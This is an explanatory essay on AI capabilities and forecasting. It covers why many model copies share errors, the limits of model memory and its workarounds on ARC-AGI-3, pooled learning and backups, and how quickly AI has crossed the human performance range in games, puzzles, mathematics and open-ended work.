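This affects whether an owner should run many copies or give one copy more time, a choice *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes as scaling out or scaling up. Averaging the answers of 16 agents with independent errors divides the error by four, the square root of 16. Giving one agent 16 times the computation might divide its error by two or by eight, depending on how well it uses the time. So the team can be more accurate if one agent gains little from thinking longer. When the agents all make the same errors, averaging their answers gains almost nothing, and it is better to give the extra computation to one agent.

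### What checking and variety can repair

Debate between copies doesn't remove a mistake they share. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, three rounds of debate reduced the spread of the copies' answers by 93 percent but hardly changed their shared error, so the agreement was not a sign of accuracy.

Using different models helps a little. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6 percent compared with teams of identical copies, though no mixture beat the most accurate model working with copies of itself. Different models learn from much of the same text, so they also share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent.

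On 98.4 percent of those questions, however, at least one of the 15 had the right answer. Some of that is luck, as with any large group guessing at multiple-choice questions. But a perfect checker could have picked out a correct answer almost every time, while counting votes rejected many of them. Mathematics and programming come close to having such a checker. A computer can test a proof or a piece of code without sharing the mistakes of the model that wrote it, so it doesn't matter if 999 copies fail in the same way, as long as one succeeds.

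Elsewhere, the checker is usually a person or another copy. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) recommends examining the reasoning behind each answer instead of counting how many agents gave it. This can work even when the agents have identical weights, because spotting a bad step is often easier than avoiding it. A copy told to look up every case a contract cites may notice that one doesn't exist, even though it would have invented the same case when drafting. But it won't notice a misunderstanding of the law that it shares with the copy that wrote the draft.

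Giving the copies different roles has helped less than one might hope. When Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each agent its own instructions for approaching the question, the answers improved, but not by enough to rule out chance once they allowed for the number of methods they tried. Roles probably help more when they come with different evidence or tools, as they did for the agents that read news and official filings in the financial tests.

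A co-ordinator who checks everyone's work also seems to help, though it is unclear how much. Kim and colleagues estimate that mistakes multiplied 17-fold in teams whose agents worked separately, compared with a single agent, but only 4.4-fold in teams with a co-ordinator. They inferred those figures from the text the agents produced while working. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent did, so unchecked copies may be much less dangerous, and checking them much less useful, than the larger figures suggest.

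## Memory, learning and backups

An office clerk who has checked the same supplier's invoices for a year knows which mistakes to look for. A thousand copies of a language model could check every supplier's invoices in an hour, but the next morning they would retain nothing from the job unless they or someone else had written it down.

An AI built around a language model can store files on a disk, which is usually what people have in mind when they say machines have perfect memory. It also has knowledge in its weights, a working memory in its context window, and some ability to learn from its own experience. It is much better than a person at some of these and much worse at others.

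| Kind of memory | Where it sits | Leading systems of late 2026 compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Exact storage | Files, databases and logs | Far above |
| General knowledge | The weights | Far above in breadth, but prone to confident errors |
| Working memory | The context window | Far above in the amount of text, less reliable when the text is very long |
| Lasting learning from experience | Mostly notes, since use doesn't change the weights | Far below |

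### Reciting a speech and forgetting yesterday

A program can log every token that a model reads or writes and retrieve it years later without an error. A model that wrote 100 tokens a second for a year would produce about 13 gigabytes of text, which fits on a phone. The difficulty is finding the relevant part of the log and adding it to the model's input when it is needed.

During training, each passage slightly adjusts the model's weights instead of being stored as a file. A famous speech that appears on thousands of web pages adjusts them the same way thousands of times, so the model can recite it. A remark that appears once usually changes them too little to be recovered. The weights also don't have room for all the text. Ten trillion tokens of training text take up about 40,000 gigabytes, roughly a hundred times the 405 gigabytes taken up by a model with 405 billion one-byte weights,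 and compression can't shrink the text that much.

That is still far more than any person knows, but the knowledge has odd gaps. GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, but when given her name, it usually couldn't name her son. The text it had learned from nearly always mentioned him first.

Whatever a model works out during a conversation is not stored in its weights, so it is lost when the conversation ends. The closest human comparison is a patient with amnesia, such as Henry Molaison. After brain surgery in 1953, he kept his vocabulary, most of his older memories and above-average intelligence, but could hardly form new memories of facts or events. If the first AGI has this weakness, it will resemble a limited human in one way, though not a human of low ability.

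People can hold only about four unrelated items in mind at once, while Google has offered context windows of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, since 2024. But the clerk also remembers this morning and last month, and a model without notes has to keep those memories in its window too. Faster chips make the model run out of room sooner. At 100 tokens a second, it fills a million-token window in less than three hours, and at 750 it takes 22 minutes.

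### A score of zero

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, measured these weaknesses with tests adapted from those psychologists give people. They define AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its abilities, and they score ten abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total. GPT-4 scored 27 percent overall and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, but both scored zero on long-term memory storage.

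To test an AI's memory, an examiner might ask for the name of someone it met yesterday, the ending of a draft novel it read yesterday, or a grocery list. Most people would find these questions easy, but GPT-5 got no credit for linking new facts, remembering the gist of a story, or exact recall.

GPT-5 scored four out of ten for retrieving what it already knew, because it produced ideas fluently but often made things up. It also scored four out of ten for working memory, which *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) breaks down into full marks for text, a quarter for images and video, half for combining different kinds of material, and nothing for sound. The plain average of these four parts is 44 out of 100. On a measure that multiplies them together, so that one failure pulls down the total, GPT-5 scores about 2.

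A high average score can hide a lack of long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total score of 90 percent and no long-term storage would still be badly impaired. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) doubts that such a system would count as generally intelligent, and argues that long context windows and searches only "fake persistence". Morris and colleagues also require an AGI to be able to learn new skills. If people only call a system an AGI once it has lasting memory, the first AGI will have that memory but will arrive later.

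In 2026, Google DeepMind's researchers still listed retaining new knowledge as a clear weakness of models. The best-documented progress since GPT-5 has come from software that works around this weakness.

### Notes, searches, summaries and new weights

The simplest way to work around a model's limited memory is to have it keep notes. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an AI that plays unfamiliar games and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and the code it may reuse. The files remain available after the context window fills up, but they only help if the model identified the right information as important at the time.

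Another fix is retrieval, in which a program searches stored documents and puts the relevant passages into the window. This works well for written facts but less well for the clerk's sense that a supplier has become careless over the past year, because no single document records it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that retrieval hides the lack of a memory that changes with experience.

Compaction replaces a long conversation with a summary, which frees space in the context window so the model can continue. Each summary loses some information. If each one keeps 95 percent of what will matter later, only 36 percent is left after 20 summaries. A model writing 100 tokens a second into a million-token window would reach its 20th summary in a little over two days. The real loss may be smaller, because a good summary drops the least useful details first. Still, this loss helps explain why a model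 can perform well over an hour but poorly over a week.

The most ambitious repair is to change the model's weights, which is what continual learning usually means. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an add-on that keeps adjusting as the model works, such as a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. Suppose a model contains a table of 10,000 by 10,000 weights. The developer leaves that table unchanged and trains two much smaller ones, 10,000 by 16 and 16 by 10,000, then adds their product to the original. That is 320,000 numbers to train instead of 100 million, so each customer could have a separate adapter.

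Even when updating a model's weights takes little compute, teaching it a new fact can be difficult. One reading changes the weights only slightly, so developers usually have to present the fact many times in different words. Larger changes can damage other abilities that depend on the same weights, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. People can learn a colleague's name from one introduction without getting worse at other things.

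### Learning an unfamiliar game

The best test of how much the workarounds can do is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that ARC Prize launched in March 2026. At each step the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by trying actions and seeing what changes, then use what it has learned on later levels.

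ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. It set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who finished it. An AI scores 100 percent if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. This is a high standard because the median excludes people who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

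Leading models scored very poorly at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and by July the best result was GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. That low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics, so its staff examined how the test software handled the model.

The software threw away Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also discarded the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

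In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent with an adapter that kept its reasoning state between requests and compacted long histories. On games that Astra solved with and without the adapter, the adapter made it about 3.7 times faster and halved its token use. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives later scores on both setups for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and a standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's higher score is from ARC Prize's *Results* and must come from a non-standard setup.

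| Model | Standard setup | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The models score almost the same in the right-hand column but are more than 30 points apart in the other. One possible reason is that some are better than others at writing useful notes to themselves.

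### Reading the gap

Astra had the same weights in both tests, so the difference must come from what it could carry forward. The two headline scores aren't quite comparable, because it ran at its maximum reasoning setting for one and at a lower setting for the other. At the maximum setting in both tests, it scored 62.7 and 98.6 percent.

The usual explanation, that the adapter helped by keeping the private reasoning, may also be incomplete. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2 percent on the standard setup and 96.7 percent with the adapter. Those runs should have had little or no private reasoning to keep, so much of the gain probably came from how the adapter preserved the history of play.

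Some of the publicity exaggerated how much the model itself had improved. The Next Web notes that many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Astra had used an adapter. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still an enormous gain for two months.

ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare companies on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter gives a fairer comparison with people, because the human testers didn't forget their plans after every move, so neither column is the model's true score. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) compares the weights to genes, which produce plants of different heights in different soils, and argues that testers should measure whole systems. It also cites the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who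 asked how different a notebook is from memory if someone always relies on it to remember addresses. An employer has little reason to care where the memory is, as long as the work gets done.

Better software can add more than memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. Sol then scored 95 percent on the public games, up from 38 percent with OpenAI's two settings. When Sol scored poorly on a game, the researchers reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which helped a little. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition, gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, and let it search the record with code.

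The scores are good evidence against one argument that AGI is far away. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from November 2025, argues that general intelligence means learning quickly, and that AI learns thousands of times too slowly. Its main example is AlphaStar, which practised *StarCraft* for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. A professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have only 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much. AlphaStar's weights were frozen after training, and some top players suspected that its win rate levelled off because the few people at that level played it repeatedly and learned to beat it.

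This is a fair description of learning through weights, but learning inside the context window can be much faster. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Its vast training presumably made this possible, but it had not trained on those games. A broadly trained model can apparently learn a small new environment about as quickly as a person can, or faster.

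ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a system can retain what it learns over a long period, because its notes last for only one game. The clerk's job is more like a thousand games in a row, where something learned in the third may matter in the nine-hundredth. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most office work. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that soon after GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score, users complained that it repeated steps in loops during long tasks and stopped to ask strange questions.

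### Learning in many places at once

Copies of a model could make up for slow learning by sharing it. Geoffrey Hinton has argued since 2023 that this is the most important advantage digital minds have over biological ones. Suppose *n* copies start with the same weights and each does different work. Each calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in every weight would affect its errors. All the copies then make the same update:

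new weights = old weights − *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *n*

Here *g*₁ is the first copy's gradient and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. Afterwards the copies are still identical, and each has learned something from what happened to the others. Developers already train large models this way, with different chips processing different text.

People can't do this because no two brains are wired the same way, so the strength of a connection in one brain would be meaningless in another. The clerk has to explain what she knows in words, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries only about a hundred bits of information. Copies of a large model can exchange hundreds of billions of numbers in one update.

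That comparison is misleading because most of those numbers are noise, and a sentence like "the side door is locked" can be more useful than a gigabyte of them. Averaging also has diminishing returns. If the noise is independent, using a hundred times as many copies makes the average only ten times more precise, and it still produces only one update. So the 2,500 years of experience a day that Steinhardt forecasts wouldn't be equivalent to one person studying for 2,500 years, because the copies can't build on each other's discoveries until the next update.

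Companies rarely let a deployed model learn from all its users like this, for good reasons. A contract that one customer uploads could surface in a competitor's conversation. Users could deliberately teach the model something false or dangerous. The model would keep changing after its developer had tested it for safety. Most conversations also don't give a reliable sign of whether the answer was good, and training on bad answers makes a model worse.

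Giving each customer separate weights would protect their secrets but raise the cost. An AI service is cheap partly because hundreds of users can share each read of the weights from memory. Small adapters reduce this problem, since users can still share the rest of the weights.

Developers therefore tend to collect the conversations they are allowed to use, filter them, and include them in a later round of training. Some update their models more quickly where the feedback is clear. In 2025 the company behind the code editor Cursor said it updated the model that suggests programmers' next edits several times a day, based on which suggestions they accepted. General advice offers no such signal, so faster updating again favours the work that is easiest to check.

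Copies of an AI could make up for much of its slow learning by pooling what they learn. If an AI needs 2,500 times as much practice as a person, 2,500 copies could together learn in a year what a person learns in a year. This would work for tax returns, which are much the same everywhere, but not for learning how one small office does things, because there aren't 2,500 offices like it to learn from.

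Copies can also share what they learn by writing notes, which the others can read immediately and without any training. This is slower than exchanging weights and has all the drawbacks of notes, but people can inspect the notes and delete whatever is wrong.

### Saving and restoring

A checkpoint saved during training contains the model's weights, the training algorithm's running averages, and the run's position in the training text. Large training runs depend on checkpoints. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, on about 16,000 chips, faults and maintenance interrupted the work 466 times in 54 days. Each time, engineers restarted from a recent checkpoint and lost only the work done since.

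Saving copies of an AI partway through their work takes little storage beyond one backup of the weights, which serves every copy. The owner needs to add only each copy's context window and any files it is using. A full million-token window is about four megabytes of text, so a thousand of them would take about four gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

Restoring a saved copy recovers its knowledge, its habits and its place in the job. The restored copy may not produce the same words as the original, because models sample tokens partly at random. Even without that randomness, small differences in how chips round numbers can change one word and then everything after it. The restored copy also lacks anything learned after the save, as a restored emulation would.

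Restoring an AI from a backup doesn't undo its actions in the world. If an AI clerk pays the wrong supplier on Tuesday and its owner restores Monday's version, the money is still missing. The restored clerk also has no record of the payment and may pay the supplier again. The owner therefore has to tell it what happened, as people do when a colleague returns from a long absence.

Anything outside the saved files can also change or disappear. The clerk may depend on a bank's website, another company's search engine or a password that could expire. A business that rents its AI doesn't have the weights, so it can save its documents and conversations but can restore the AI only if the developer still offers the same model. Those records may also lack the model's private reasoning. Astra's scores on the standard setup suggest how much worse a copy might work if it were restored with its notes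 but without the rest of its state.

Rare hardware creates a similar problem. A model that runs on Cerebras wafers can also run on ordinary chips, because the weights are the same, but it will think more slowly. If the backup machine is too small, the owner has to shrink the model. Frieder fit a model with 176 billion weights onto a single graphics chip by removing parts of it and storing others at three bits per weight, then training it to limit the damage. Such a model may work very well, but it is no longer an exact copy. One of Hinton's analog machines could not be restored from a backup, because its knowledge depends on the quirks of one device, so the owner would have to teach a new machine from the beginning.

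## How long would AI stay at the level of a limited human?

Suppose the first AGI is only as capable as a mediocre clerk and is expensive to run. If AI stays at that level for ten years, employers and governments will have time to get used to it. But if a brilliant system replaces it within two weeks, hardly anyone will ever use it, and it will have made no difference, even though the limited-human view described it correctly.

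How long AI would stay at the level of a limited human depends on how far apart a poor human mind and a great one are, and on how quickly developers can get AI from one to the other.

### The village idiot and Einstein

In his lectures, Yudkowsky used to draw a line with "Village Idiot" at one end and "Einstein" at the other. He said most people imagine intelligence this way because the only minds they deal with are human. Then he drew a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and nothing to their right.

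Yudkowsky defended the longer line in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. The village idiot and Einstein both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein's advantage may come from a few minor genetic differences. A chimpanzee's brain is much further from either, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart. Yudkowsky also thought human brains are badly suited to science, since they need trillions of synapses to multiply two three-digit numbers. Evolution shaped them for hunting deer and arguing over the meat, so a mind built for physics could be far better at physics than Einstein. He took his examples of such minds from science fiction and conceded that fiction is not evidence.

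Hofstadter saw the diagram at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. He told Yudkowsky, "I think Einstein should be way off on the right."

The line has no units, and people have drawn two conclusions from it. One is that there is much room above human intelligence, and the other is that AI will pass through the human range very quickly. Scott Alexander spelled out the second in his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, then for all we know it could reach an ordinary person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

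The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, because a comparatively short distance can still take a long time to cover. The last hundred metres of Everest take a climber hours, even though they are tiny compared with the distance to the Moon.

### The rocket car with a broken fuel tank

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues against inferring fast AI progress from the similarity of brains. Grace asks the reader to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look much the same, though some can go a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. You are building your own car, which is still slower than any in the yard. Because the slow cars are so similar to the fast ones, you might expect that once yours reaches two miles an hour, it will soon reach hundreds.

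A person with a severe cognitive impairment may have an excellent brain with a fault in it, but an AI developer whose best system is equally limited has no excellent design to repair. Similarly, a rocket car that crawls may only have a broken fuel tank, which you could mend in an afternoon because somebody has already designed the rest of the car. Making your own car as fast as a working rocket car might take two centuries, because it lacks that design.

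Grace adds that the brain of a dead person can closely resemble a living one. AI passed the level of a dead human long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it would soon pass the level of a living one. One reader objected that dead brains lack the electrical activity that matters most. Grace replied that this was the point, since brains can look alike and still differ in something important.

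Her last argument is that the variation in human intelligence may tell us little about how hard it is to design a better brain. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection gradually removes them. If these mutations cause much of the variation, the balance between mutation and selection determines how widely intelligence varies. People would then vary just as much whether designing a better brain was easy or very hard. Grace says she doesn't know how much of the variation mutations explain.

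The reader who raised the objection about dead brains also suggested that developers might quickly find better versions of a design they already had. Grace thought it would be strange for a field working so hard to have a good design with an easily fixed fault. This does sometimes happen, as when OpenAI nearly tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings in the software around it. But this kind of fix only brings out ability that the design already has.

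Alexander found the argument about mutations incomplete. It explains why people vary, but not why the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein would be anywhere near as large as the gap between a mouse and an ordinary person. He considered whether Hofstadter's picture might be right. Suppose that on one scale for all animals a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI takes five years to reach 20 and continues at the same rate, it will need another 45 years to reach Einstein's level, and will spend more than 37 of them between the village idiot and Einstein.

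Those scores are invented, and Alexander found only weak evidence for them in brain sizes. He also pointed out that if the scores are right, evolution produced an enormous range of intelligence in the short time since our ancestors split from the chimpanzees', so intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists. Progress would then speed up, and the 37 years could shrink to very few.

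### Fifty years of chess

Grace's reply leaves open how long the crossing takes. To find out, she and her colleagues looked up how long computers had taken to get from the level of a human beginner to the level of the best or best-trained humans:

| Task | Beginner level | Best human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts | About 1956, and before 1961 | 1994 | Over 33, perhaps 38 |
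| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 |
| Naming objects in photographs (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The end of the period when chess programs played at a human level is well documented, but the beginning is less certain. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2902 in 2006, higher than any human's before or since. Hans Moravec rated a 1957 program at about 800, a beginner's level, but gave no source. If the period ran from then until Deep Blue defeated Kasparov in 1997, it lasted 40 years.

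The dates for the other board games are rougher. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relied partly on a programmer's informed guesses about early programs, which rarely played in tournaments. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) describes its data as somewhat unreliable. The program Chinook became champion in 1994 without ever beating Marion Tinsley, who withdrew because of cancer after six draws. Even if the dates contain large errors, AI would still have taken decades to cross the human range in these games.

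ImageNet, a test of recognizing what photographs show, is the exception. The test allows five guesses per photograph. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people took it without training, and their median score was 81 percent. The better of two people who had studied the categories scored about 95 percent. Neural networks passed the first score in 2012 and the second in 2015. Both groups were so small that the gap could easily be two years or five instead of three.

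Other tasks took an intermediate amount of time. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) estimates that computers needed about 21 years to get from beginner to high professional level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* covers a real medical task, detecting eye disease in photographs. Programs started just below expert level and took about ten years to match experts, even though that gap was only a small part of the human range.

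### Are games a fair guide?

*The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (Grace, 2015) argues that AI's slow progress through the human range in narrow tasks makes slow progress through it in general ability more likely. A general system needs many skills, and if each one moves gradually through that range at a different time, the combination won't move through it any faster.

One difficulty is that a chess beginner isn't a limited human. Magnus Carlsen was once a beginner, and the office clerk could gain hundreds of rating points from a few years of study without getting any cleverer. A reader of Grace's post made this point about neural networks. Training a general model on British history will make it do far better in a history exam, and AI in general might need 20 years of progress to improve as much without that training. Those 20 years would measure the value of studying history. Much of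 the 49 years in chess may likewise measure the value of practice, since games that people take seriously tend to reward it.

Grace herself raised another difficulty. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 rating points each time their hardware doubled. She tried to estimate the equivalent gain from doubling a person's brain size. The standard deviation of brain size is about 10 percent, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. Brain size has a correlation of about a third with intelligence, so a person with a doubled brain would be about two standard deviations more intelligent, which she thought might be worth 300 points at chess.

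The highest human chess rating is about 2,100 points above a beginner's 800. A program that gains 30 to 60 points per doubling of computation needs 35 to 70 doublings to cover that distance, but one that gains 300 points per doubling needs only seven. The computation used in the largest AI training runs has recently grown fourfold a year, or two doublings, so seven would take three and a half years. This calculation is very rough. Grace calls each of the correlations problematic, and people with larger brains may differ in other ways. But it shows how a method that gains more from extra hardware could cross in a few years a range that took chess programs half a century.

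Progress within a single game can also be uneven. Alexander points out that in September 2015 no program had beaten a professional Go player in a fair game. Six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Go programs had needed decades to reach the level of good amateurs, but a new method raised them from there to the top professional level in months.

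### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025 Yudkowsky publicly agreed that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". Some readers thought he was conceding too much, because they had taken the diagram to be about how much intelligence is possible above Einstein's level. He confirmed that he meant the time AI takes to get from one apparent level to the other.

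He also argued in his own defence that the crossing had so far taken about five years, less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, and that arguably AI had only reached the village idiot's level in 2024, with OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1. This is a good defence of the diagram, since 7 percent is a small part of the line, but a poor one of the forecasts that people based on it. Five years is long enough for a parliament to pass a law and amend it. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had expected a sudden local jump in AI ability, and by "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

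One of several proposed explanations for the slower crossing is that language models make up for mediocre intelligence with enormous knowledge, including knowledge of how to solve standard problems. On this view, AI has moved through the human range more slowly because adding knowledge improves performance more slowly than adding intelligence would. As evidence, models need far more examples than people do to learn most things. But since this explanation was proposed, AI has made some of its quickest progress on puzzles that require almost no knowledge, so it can't be the whole explanation.

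Another explanation is that models learn by imitating human text. The internet has plenty of writing by ordinary people but much less by geniuses, so each step beyond the ordinary level takes new research. If so, the gap between the village idiot and Einstein could be as small as Yudkowsky thought, and AI is crossing it slowly only because developers happen to train it this way.

If the imitation account were right, progress should have slowed once models were writing like people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found no such slowdown. They timed skilled people on a range of software tasks and used those times to estimate the task length at which an AI's chance of success fell to 50 percent. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. A defender of the imitation account can reply that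 completing software tasks isn't the same as being intelligent, but then needs another way to measure the slowdown.

Some still argue that current models are not AGI, because they work differently from human minds, and that real AGI will pass through the level of a limited human almost instantly. Nobody can refute this before AGI exists. If it is true, the gradual progress of the past few years can't be used to predict how much warning people will get.

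### Two years of puzzles and proofs

Most AI tests have no score for an ordinary person, which makes it hard to say when AI was at that level. ARC-AGI-2 offers a better comparison. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 people, who typically spent two or three minutes on each puzzle. They solved 66 percent of the test grids they attempted in the final set, and neither their occupations nor their mathematical backgrounds clearly predicted how well they did.

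| Date | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | System |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3.0% | OpenAI's o3 |
| End of 2025 | 37.6% | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 5 February 2026 | 69.2% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 19 February 2026 | 77.1% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
| December 2026 | 91.3% | Fields Model, winner of the ARC Prize contest |

Chollet and colleagues treat any score under 5 percent as noise, so AI scores rose from noise to above the average person's in less than nine months. The score for the end of 2025 is from ARC Prize (2025), and the two from February are from a listing by AI Stats that uses the models' release dates. Some other entries in that listing are inferred from related models, so the month when AI passed the average person is approximate. Counting human results by puzzle instead raises the average person's score to 75 percent, which would make that date only two weeks later.

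AI at the same level then became much cheaper. Contest entrants must use limited hardware with no internet connection. Faisal reports that the winning score rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent a year later. Frieder scored 87 percent on the public leaderboard with an open model that ran for twelve hours on four modest graphics chips. So the ability that leading companies first sold in February was available to almost anyone by December.

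Progress on the previous version of the test was much slower. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored 20 percent. By early 2024 the best score was still only about 34 percent, although developers had made their basic language models more than 10,000 times larger. At the end of 2024 a preview of o3 reached 88 percent, at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. The rise from 20 to 88 percent took over four years, and most of it came in the last year, when systems began to reason at length or adapt to each puzzle. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 may have taken only nine months partly because developers already knew how to approach this kind of puzzle.

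In mathematics, AI has crossed a wider range of human ability. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could outperform the typical student in advanced high-school exams. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes later progress at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems reached the silver-medal standard, but experts had to translate the problems into formal language, and the computers needed days. In 2025 a single model reached the gold-medal standard using the original wording and within the time limit.

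Research mathematics followed soon after. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol could solve 83 percent of the hardest group of problems in FrontierMath, and in September GPT-6 Astra reached 98 percent, which OpenAI regards as the test's ceiling. OpenAI also says Astra has helped to solve long-standing open problems, such as in its work on prime gaps. A person of ordinary ability would score close to zero on FrontierMath, so these scores are at the upper end of the human range. In about three and a half years, AI went from a good school pupil's mathematics to new results on problems that professionals had worked on for decades.

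If Yudkowsky was right that AI reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, he may have conceded too much about mathematics. Two years is far longer than the weeks he had imagined, but chess took half a century.

Margondai and colleagues find a similar pace in other subjects. On a set of graduate-level science questions written in late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65 percent and the best model scored 39 percent. About a year later, the best models were ahead of the experts. Where AI has passed experts on short, well-defined tasks, it has usually taken one to two years to go from well below their level to at least matching it. Margondai and colleagues warn that test scores overstate ability, partly because some questions leak into the training text. Leaks are less of a concern for the Olympiad because its problems are new each year.

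### Work with no answer key

AI has been much slower to cross the human range in long jobs whose goals are unclear. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which AI agents worked at a simulated software company, where they had to browse the web, write code and talk to simulated colleagues. The best agents completed about 30 percent of the tasks by themselves. Two years later, the best AI did acceptable work on 15.8 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The tests differ, so the lower figure doesn't mean that AI got worse. AI had not come close to a dependable professional on either kind of work.

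Nobody knows where a limited human would score on these tests. A beginner might match the Remote Labor Index's paid professionals on 5 percent of the projects or on 40 percent, so AI could still be below the limited-human level at this work or already above it. Testing a few hundred ordinary people, as ARC-AGI-2 did, would show which is true fairly cheaply.

Whether AI systems of about 2025 performed like an expert or a limited human depended heavily on the length of the job. *PaperBench* (2025) had an AI and eight people who had or were working toward machine-learning doctorates try to reproduce the results of research papers. OpenAI's o1 was ahead at first, while the people were presumably still reading, but they overtook it after 24 hours. Margondai and colleagues describe another comparison in which AI agents scored about four times as high as experts when both had two hours, but half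 as high as the experts when both had 32.

AI also tends to do better when the job is clearly defined. OpenAI's GDPval test consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a report to a given specification. In 2025, professionals judged the best model's work at least as good as an experienced colleague's on just under half of the tasks. At about the same time, the best AI could complete only 2.5 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both tests rely on human judges, so the lack of an automatic check can't explain the difference. The freelance projects are larger, and the worker has to infer more of what the client wants.

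*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same point about AI research. Tests provide a self-contained problem and quick feedback, while real researchers have to choose what to work on, co-ordinate with other teams and wait days for results. The paper still considers AI fairly likely to match the best human researchers within years. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, expected the model to do best where computers can check the answers, and to have a lot of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

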